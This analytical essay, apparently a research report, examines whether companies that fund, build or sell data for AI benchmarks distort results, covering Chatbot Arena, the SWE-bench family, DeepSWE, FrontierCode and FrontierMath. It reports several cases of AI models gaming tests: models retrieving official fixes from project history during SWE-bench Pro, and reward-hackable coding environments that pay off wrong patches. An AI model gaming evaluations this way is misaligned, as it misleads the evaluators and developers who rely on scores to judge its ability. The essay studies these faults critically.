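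Karpathy pictures all possible tasks as a space where similar tasks lie close together and benchmarks occupy small pockets. He says teams at AI labs "inevitably" build training environments next to those pockets, so models become especially good at the tasks there. He calls this a new art form of training on the test set, and asks what it would look like to beat every benchmark and still not have general intelligence.

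Karpathy has worked inside leading labs, but the review offers no measurements, and the important unknown is how far gains from training for a benchmark extend to other tasks. If practice on office tasks also improves coding, as Surge reports, they may extend fairly far. The rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index also counts against the most pessimistic reading. The argument is strongest for narrow tests that are easy to grade, where a developer can create practice tasks similar to everything on the test.

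### Choosing the luckiest of many

A short calculation shows how much a developer gains by testing many versions and releasing the top scorer. Suppose it has 27 versions of a model, each of which truly succeeds on 50% of tasks, and tries them all on a 500-task benchmark. The standard error, the typical size of the luck in one score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0224, or 2.24 points

With 27 independent tries, the luckiest is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The developer should therefore expect its top version to score about 54.5%, although it is no better than the others. The excess depends on the number of versions and the number of tasks:

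| Versions tested | Excess with 67 tasks | With 500 tasks | With 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 9.4 points | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 27 | 12.2 points | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 15.3 points | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |

These figures are somewhat too high for real versions of one model, which tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If the correlation between their scores is r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.5, the excess of 4.5 points falls to 3.2.

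Real versions also differ in ability, so choosing the top scorer is partly justified. If ability and luck each vary with a standard deviation of 2.24 points, the best of 27 versions will score about 6.3 points above average, and half of that lead will be real. The developer is right to release that version, but it should publish a score from a second test on fresh tasks instead of the one it used to choose the version. The second test would remove the half that comes from luck.

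### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena, under invented names, in the period before Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It also found 10 from Google and none from academic labs. The site let developers test such variants, see the results and choose which one to release, without publishing the other scores.

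Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models unusually rarely. They examined about 2 million comparisons ("battles") covering 243 models from 42 developers.

To see how much a developer could gain by choosing which score to publish, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so neither result shows a real difference in quality. This supports the researchers' point, because a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from luck as much as from quality.

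The simulations are less helpful. In one part of the paper, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50.

Private testing also brought developers data. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every question visitors put to that model, so more variants mean more questions. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated how the data divided between January 2024 and March 2025:

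| Recipient | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together | 62.8% |
| 83 models with downloadable weights | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Old questions help with future ones because visitors repeat questions. In January, 7.3% of the questions Cohere had received in December 2024 came up again word for word.

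The researchers then tested whether training on this data pays off. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-weight Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only how much of the material came from Arena battles. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard with those of a similar-sized Llama model:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
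|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, giving the paper's much-quoted relative gain of 112%. MMLU scores fell slightly, but MMLU is a poor check on this kind of training because a model could become much more helpful in conversation without improving at multiple-choice questions. A better check would have been to ask people who don't use the Arena to judge the model's answers.

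As an example of where such incentives lead, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one people could download. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded, the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and changed their rules.

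### The operators' reply

The company that operates the site, now called Arena, disputed much of the paper by Singh and colleagues. It said any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine. It denied that the practice was secret, citing its March 2024 policy. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, did mention working with model providers on "preview testing" in its post from that month.

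Some of the dispute is about definitions. Arena objected that open models account for 40.9% of its data, while the paper put the share at about 9%. The paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings it to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

As Arena pointed out, the 112% gain was measured with a fixed set of questions and a judge model, without human votes. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that Arena-Hard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation might not hold for a model that has just been trained on Arena data, because the training may help more on one test than the other.

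The paper's simulation shows a selection effect of 100 Elo points, while Arena's analysis puts it at about 11 after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. A rough calculation fits Arena's estimate fairly well. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.91 percentage points, or about 6.3 Elo, and the luckiest of 50 equal models would gain about 14 Elo. With Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the luckiest of 27 would gain about 22. The simulation's 100 points are therefore far more than luck would produce among equally good models. Still, even 11 points matters on a leaderboard where people celebrate leads of 5 to 20.

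Arena also said in its first response that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison was disappointed with this answer, because a developer can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. New votes reduce the part of that score that is due to luck. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and gets 2,000 more after release, and all votes count equally, an 11-point excess from luck falls to 6.6 points. New votes don't correct for a model that developers chose or trained to please this particular crowd, because the same crowd casts the new votes.

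### What the platform has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Here is how they compare with the company's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every submitted score, including private variants | No. Developers see private results and can withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit. Multiple variants allowed, subject to capacity |
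| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose models for battles more fairly | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Yes |

Arena has added other protections. Since at least September 2025, the date of an earlier version of its policy (LMArena, 2025), the site has marked scores as preliminary if they rest on votes from before the model's release. The 30 April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets developers list a model up to two weeks before release if they confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena removes the model if the released one is different. Arena also publishes its changes of method in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which reports that in May it found and corrected for an advantage that models had in some battles when a model from the same company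 had written the earlier part of the conversation.

These changes deal with luck and mislabelled models much better than with coupling. Arena still gives developers conversations from the tests of their unreleased models, expressly to help them improve those models. It now also makes its money from those developers. The company began selling evaluations in September 2025, and LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use them to improve their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue from the service had reached $100 million by June 2026.

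### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Machine learning researchers have long worked to raise their scores on the same benchmarks, and this has gone better than critics feared. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the studies on training for the test task, makes the fullest case for this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Hardt takes the objections seriously, including Goodhart's law, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world. The defence rests largely on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition models.

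If all that reuse had spoiled ImageNet, its best models should do badly on new photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, using the same sources and following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equal to about five years of progress.

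But models that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one, and their leads grew. If they had merely adapted to the old photographs, we would expect their leads to shrink. The researchers attributed the drop in scores to slightly harder images.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as large as ImageNet but very different from it, and trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar improvements from one to the next. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* concludes that rankings, unlike absolute scores, carry over between datasets, and that rankings are therefore the main scientific product of a benchmark.

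This is good evidence that people can raise their scores on a benchmark for years and still make progress. But that progress depends on conditions that weaken or disappear when the same party sets the test and supplies the training data.

Equal preparation matters most. Salaudeen and Hardt trained every design on the same images, so a better rank meant a better design. On a data seller's benchmark, some developers have bought the seller's practice tasks and others haven't, so a better rank may only mean that a developer bought more of them. Later work by Zhang, Hardt and colleagues supports this distinction. They found that rankings agreed much better across benchmarks once every model had been trained for each test.

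The gains from raising a benchmark score also differ in how widely they apply. Researchers who worked to raise ImageNet scores were looking for model designs, and a good design can learn from almost any photographs. When a developer buys five thousand expense claims to train on, the improvement is tied more closely to expense claims.

New test questions from the same source are also less informative when the seller has supplied the training data. The ImageNet replication could detect adaptation to particular photographs because the models had never seen the new ones. If a seller refreshed its benchmark with new claims by the same accountants, its clients' models would probably keep their ranks. The refresh would show that the models hadn't memorised the old claims, but not that they could handle claims by other people. A check like *ImageNot*, which uses material from a very different source,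 would be more informative.

Finally, readers can't learn from a ranking how much work a model can do. Mercor made a claim about that when it advertised a rise from 5% to 25%, but the claim depends on absolute scores, which Hardt concedes don't carry over.

The office example shows that coupling can also reverse a ranking. One developer bought the seller's training set, and its model scored 70.2 on the seller's benchmark. Another developer trained mostly on incomplete claims and policy questions, and its model scored 52.4. In the office's real mix of work, the first model's usefulness is 52.8 and the second's is 56.4, so an office that trusted the leaderboard would choose the less useful model.

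## What does the succession of coding benchmarks show?

Since 2023, five well-known benchmarks have tested whether AI models can repair and extend real software. Four of them came from companies with a stake in the results:

| Benchmark | Published | Maker | The maker's business | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2023 | Academic researchers | Research | Past fixes in 12 Python projects |
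| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI | AI models | 500 tasks selected from SWE-bench |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | Scale AI | Training data and evaluations | Past changes in public and private projects |
| DeepSWE | May 2026 | Datacurve | Training data and evaluations for coding | 113 new tasks in 91 open-source projects |
| FrontierCode | June 2026 | Cognition | A coding agent, Devin | 150 tasks by the maintainers of 36 open-source projects |

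Competitors and outsiders have examined most of these tests in detail, which makes it easier to distinguish the effects of coupling from faults that any benchmark might have.

### From a bug report to a test task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from open-source projects on GitHub. A user posts an issue to report a fault or ask for a feature. A developer then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, often with new tests to check it. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the code and close the issue.

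For each task, the benchmark's makers restore the code to its state before the change and give the model the text of the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests used for grading. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the fault. The second set passes on the old code and is run again to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model has to pass all the tests without seeing them.

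This is a very cheap way to get a grader, because the project's developers have already written the tests for their own use and nobody has to pay an expert to define a good answer. The method is just as cheap for training. Trofimova, Litvintseva and Yangel (2025), of the cloud company Nebius, built the automated pipeline behind SWE-rebench to relieve shortages of both training tasks and fresh test tasks. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers tasks in complete codebases that are "Compatible with SWE-bench out of the box." An AI developer can therefore get practice material for SWE-bench from companies that had no part in making the benchmark.

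A project's tests only had to check one particular change, so a correct solution written differently can fail them. Pylint, which looks for mistakes in Python code, includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's parts. Someone reported in one issue that the tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code on whether a value should be text, a number or something else. The developer who fixed this put part of the solution into a new function called `get_annotation`. The new tests load that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model could fix the diagrams with a function called something else, and the test file would stop with an error before checking any diagrams.

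### OpenAI's audit of its own selection

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers soon quoted Verified scores in most of their announcements, and OpenAI also used the benchmark to track its own models for safety decisions. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

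To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had serious faults:

- Narrow tests, in 49 problems (35.5%), demand details that the description doesn't mention, like Pylint's function name.
- Wide tests, in 26 problems (18.8%), check for extra features. In one case, a developer of the maths library SymPy had fixed three issues in one pull request, but the task describes only one of them and tests all three.
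- The other 7 problems (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model had trouble solving, where faults are likely to be common. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the whole benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%, partly because it trusted the original review by three engineers. If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

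GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a setting called `edit_only`, although the problem description doesn't explicitly call for it. The model's written reasoning drew on information from its training that Django introduced this setting in about version 4.1. A model that can reproduce the original fix from its training data can pass an unfair test that a more skilful programmer would fail, so contamination helps a model more when tests are narrow.

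OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark, over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solutions, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some solutions or problem descriptions. Claude, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how often each model did this, so readers can't work out how many points came from memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

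### Would the projects accept the passing patches?

Tests can also be too lenient. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for incorrect patches (sets of code changes) that would pass the tests, and found one for 28.5% of 49 sampled Verified tasks. The same approach worked on 25% of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments. A model that trains on such tasks can earn rewards for wrong fixes, and a benchmark with equally weak tests will then count those fixes as correct.

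Rajan also compared tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, using results from 134 model submissions. Models scored 14.1 percentage points higher on the tasks with weak tests. If wrong patches explain the whole difference, they add about 0.285 × 14.1 = 4.0 points to the average score. The true figure may be lower, because the weakly tested tasks could be easier in ways the ratings don't reflect.

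*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests and examined 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. The logic was wrong in 46 of them, and another 29 fixed the main case but missed related ones. The rest mixed up data types or failed on extreme values.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a more practical check of how useful passing patches are. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

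Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' verdicts were on average 24 points lower than scores from the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower before it. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke something else or didn't fix the fault. Under the automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but under the maintainers' verdicts that fell to tasks of about 8 minutes.

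METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions would probably have prevented many of the rejections. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. The models in the study are now more than a year old, and nobody has repeated it with current ones.

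The study is less clear about whether scores have been rising faster than ability. The automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' verdicts, but this difference wasn't significant at the 5% level. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence that the gap was growing.

### SWE-bench Pro: a harder test with the same kind of grader

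Scale AI's researchers designed SWE-bench Pro with 1,865 longer tasks, divided into public, held-out and commercial sets, according to Tessl, a company that makes tools for software developers. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. VentureBeat notes that Scale, besides selling training data, provides evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks.

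The tasks still came from software projects' past work, and the projects' tests graded the solutions. In May 2026 Datacurve, which was launching a rival benchmark, published an audit of Pro. It picked 30 tasks at random and had ten model set-ups attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the task. VentureBeat reports that Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time.

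VentureBeat also gives an overall error rate of about 32%. If that is right, the two figures must be shares of all attempts, with 24% being correct solutions that failed and 8.5% wrong ones that passed. If the first were a share of correct solutions only and the second a share of wrong ones only, the overall rate would lie between 8.5% and 24%. If they are shares of all attempts, grading errors lowered the average score by 15.5 points, so bad graders can make models look worse than they are.

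Another fault helped the models, because the test environment contained the project's later history, including the official fix. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 had looked up the answer in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed, which accounted for about 18% and 25% of their passes, respectively. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which had no rival coding test to promote, confirmed in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that models could find existing fixes in the history or online. It removed the history and blocked access to GitHub.

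CAIS also found that scores depend heavily on a model's tools. GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3% of the tasks with a plain command line and 50.7% with Codex, OpenAI's coding software.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited the benchmark it had recommended in February, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks in the public set. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set). Software engineers, working five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The faults again included overly strict tests and missing requirements, as well as misleading descriptions and tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

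The record score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but if the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound. So the model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. The engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with some other main fault. The model may have passed these by guessing what the hidden tests required, recalling the original fix or finding it during the test. OpenAI had reported in February that models had memorized much less of Pro than of Verified, so memorization may not be the main explanation.

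An audit of the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. It is described on the page of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's makers and got no reply.

### DeepSWE and the company behind it

Datacurve designed DeepSWE to avoid both memorised solutions and borrowed tests. According to Epoch AI, it wrote the 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models couldn't have learned them from the projects' public history. The graders check what the program does and accept any function names. The tasks are also bigger, with official solutions that add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 in Pro.

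The models' scores were much further apart than on Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which gets 39% on Pro, scored zero. VentureBeat suggests that some mid-tier models had benefited from easier and possibly contaminated benchmarks. The length of the new tasks could explain Haiku's zero equally well, because a small model may be able to write 120 lines of working code but not 668.

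Datacurve sells coding data for training and evaluating language models, according to *Datacurve*, a profile by the startup investor Y Combinator. Maginative's *Datacurve Raises $15M Series A led by Chemistry* adds that the company also offers RL environments built around whole software projects. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Datacurve first uses private benchmarks to find where a client's model fails, then pays programmers to produce data for those weaknesses. Mercor runs the same cycle of testing and selling for office work. However, nobody has reported that Datacurve's customers do unusually well on DeepSWE.

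In Datacurve's own audit, the published graders accepted wrong solutions 0.3% of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1% of the time. Kim (2026) ran a simpler check in *Auditing DeepSWE* and found that four of the 113 official solutions failed their own graders. Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests unreliable or the software environment out of date. The two results are compatible, since a random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time. Kim also searched the relevant project for signs of one task's solution and found none, but didn't check whether the other 112 were original.

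The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. It was possible because Datacurve's *DeepSWE* package contains every task, grader and official solution. But anyone can now train on them too, so the benchmark was protected against contamination only until its release. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1*, the company moved grading in June to a separate environment from the one where the model works.

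### The tests that people use now

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an index of coding agents, and its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows how quickly it has replaced some of them. The index started in May 2026 with a selection of hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro. DeepSWE replaced that selection in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had found models copying solutions from the project history. FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in October.

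The November version has three equally weighted parts. The first is a 132-task version of Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0. The second is Terminal-Bench 4.1, in which models do 66 jobs by typing commands. The third consists of 124 questions about existing code and is based on Scale AI's SWE-Atlas-QnA. Two of the three come from companies that sell coding agents or training data.

FrontierCode is meant to measure what METR's maintainers judged. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They turned their standards into checks of the code's behaviour, tidiness and scope, some of which a judge model applies. A patch that fails an essential check scores zero. At the June launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

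Asking maintainers to set the standard removes some arbitrary demands but introduces their taste. In one task, the model must write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed an essential check because the maintainers wanted the function to handle the whole message. They have a good reason, since someone might later change where the function sends its output, but another competent programmer might do the same as Opus.

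Lu and colleagues say the benchmark makes 81% fewer grading errors than its competitors. In one place they use this figure for wrong solutions accepted, compared with Pro, and in another for all grading errors, compared with several benchmarks. Cognition made the measurement itself.

Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode itself, which gives some protection against selective reporting, but Epoch AI takes its DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, and its *FrontierCode 1.1* page relies on Cognition's results. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6 Luna as FrontierCode's judge model, so an OpenAI model helps grade OpenAI's other models.

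### How much of this is due to coupling?

Most of the known faults would have appeared even if different parties had set the test and supplied the training data. Models memorize SWE-bench solutions because the code is public and AI developers train on public code. The tests reject some good patches because programmers wrote the tests for another purpose. The public code and the repurposed tests both date from the original academic benchmark, and they would have distorted the scores no matter who published the later versions.

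There is also some evidence that making a benchmark doesn't give a company's models an advantage. OpenAI selected the tasks in Verified, but METR notes that Anthropic's models held the top score for most of the benchmark's history. OpenAI's selection may have helped its own models a little, but not enough to keep them in the lead.

Pro is harder to judge. The 57-point rise in scores probably reflects a good deal of real progress, along with practice on similar tasks and some copied answers. Scale's customers may have had better practice material than other developers. To test this, someone would need to know what each developer bought and compare the buyers' gains on Pro with their gains on other coding tests. Nobody has published such a comparison for Scale or Datacurve. Developers could also have trained for Pro without buying from Scale, since other companies sell similar tasks and automated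 pipelines can produce thousands more.

Commercial interests are easier to see in the audits. Datacurve published its criticism of Pro while launching DeepSWE, and Cognition did the same two weeks later with FrontierCode. OpenAI's motives were more mixed. It criticised a benchmark it had made itself and later retracted its own advice, but it also recommended privately written tests and gave its own GDPval as an example. These companies had reason to look harder for faults in other tests than in their own. The criticism of Pro still holds up, because CAIS confirmed the problem with the project history, and the audits by Datacurve, OpenAI and the LessWrong contributor all found that many correct solutions failed.

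However, trying to avoid contamination has made coupling more likely. A university group could build a benchmark from public bug reports, which cost almost nothing. New tasks that each take a maintainer 40 hours require a budget and a network of experts, which data sellers and AI companies already have. Cognition also keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, so outsiders can't run Kim's one-dollar check on them.

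## Have funders and data sellers gained from their own benchmarks?

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a developer paying for a benchmark on which its own models then set records. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to make it. The benchmark has several hundred original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch has since published enough about the deal and the test results to check some of the suspicions the deal raised.

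### What OpenAI bought

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see both the problems and the solutions, except for a planned group of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the problems or solutions to anyone else. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI could therefore run the test in-house whenever it liked.

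Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. Epoch said it should have communicated with them more systematically.

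Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Such a promise doesn't rule out hillclimbing, which means using scores on the problems to guide a model's development. OpenAI also denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3 at all. The denial is plausible for o3, which OpenAI presented only about six weeks after Epoch announced the benchmark, but it doesn't cover later models.

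### A score that nobody else could check

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, up from a previous best of 2.0% (chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The gap was similar for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's (*Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*).

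Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for o3's drop. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, allowed it more computing power, or tested it on a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290). The selection alone can't explain the drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later 290 problems included all 180, those 45 answers would give o3 at least 15.5% on the larger set.

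The low scores in Epoch's tests count somewhat against the idea that the model was trained on the solutions, because a model that had memorised them should have remembered many of them there too. But OpenAI still gained from the arrangement. It chose the conditions of its own test, while Epoch produced the figures of about 2% for other models. The comparison of 25% with 2% therefore probably reflected differences in test set-up as well as between models, and no rival could run its own test in response.

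### Problems that OpenAI could and couldn't see

Epoch later divided the results of several OpenAI models by what the company had access to. Tiers 1–3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a harder set that OpenAI commissioned afterwards. On Tier 4, Epoch keeps 20 of the 48 unpublished problems entirely to itself. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 unpublished problems but lacks the solutions to 53. The figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

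| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, we would expect its models to do better on the problems it could see. On Tier 4 they did worse on those problems, and Epoch concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's results that there was "no evidence of over-fitting." That conclusion is fair, but withholding a problem can't make it easier, so the 20 held-out problems are probably easier than the other 28. That difference could hide a real advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen.

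Comparing OpenAI's scores with those of a model from a company without access would show whether access helped. Suppose a Google model had solved 15% of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 65% of the 20 held-out problems. It would have scored 50 points higher on the held-out set, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 30 points higher. That 20-point difference would suggest that access had helped OpenAI. If Google's model had also scored 30 points higher on the held-out set, access probably made no difference. Epoch has tested other companies' models on the same problems, so it could make this comparison, but its posts give separate scores for the two sets only for OpenAI's models.

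GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the Tiers 1–3 problems for which OpenAI had the solutions than on those for which it didn't. Epoch notes that this difference isn't statistically significant. The smaller group has only 53 problems, so the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. Hiding only the solutions is also weak protection, since Wang and Heckel's models improved by training on test questions without the answers.

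### Rivals without access

The results of other companies' models are more reassuring. When GPT-5 Pro set a record on Tier 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was one problem behind. Gemini 3 Pro then held the record at 19% until GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before*. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75% (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). At the start of the year, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%.

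Developers can evidently do well on the problems without access to them, and access wasn't enough to keep OpenAI in the lead. These results don't rule out a smaller effect, since GPT-5.5 might have scored 70% without any access and Fable 5 would still have led.

The June scores come from a revised benchmark. Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems, so it corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. According to Mantell and Stewart, scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed similar. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated a ceiling on what the models of the time could solve. Some of the problems estimated to be out of reach were presumably broken.

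The errors offer another way to look for leaks. A model that had learned from the solutions would tend to repeat the wrong official answers, while one that solved the problems properly would get different ones. If OpenAI's models had matched the wrong answers much more often than Google's or Anthropic's had, that would be strong evidence of contamination. Epoch has the old answers and many of the models' attempts, so it could check for this. Scores generally rose when Epoch corrected the answers, which is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour, because a model that relied on the old answers would have lost points.

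OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on Tier 4. The benchmark can no longer separate the best models at that level, but tests whose answers nobody knew in advance can still check whether the ability is real. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a test, made of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to settle a problem with a proof that a program can verify, on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two problems, while two older OpenAI models and two Anthropic models settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts, many with bigger budgets. Two successes against none is a small difference between developers, but neither success could have come from a leaked solution.

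AI models have also improved quickly on First Proof, a set of research problems written by 11 mathematicians who don't sell training data. In February, publicly available models including GPT-5.2 Pro offered proofs for all ten problems in the first batch, and two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In June, the best model got six or seven of ten new problems right, Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Ten problems give only a rough measurement, and the second batch may not have been equally hard. Still, the rise in FrontierMath scores over the same months reflects a great deal of real progress.

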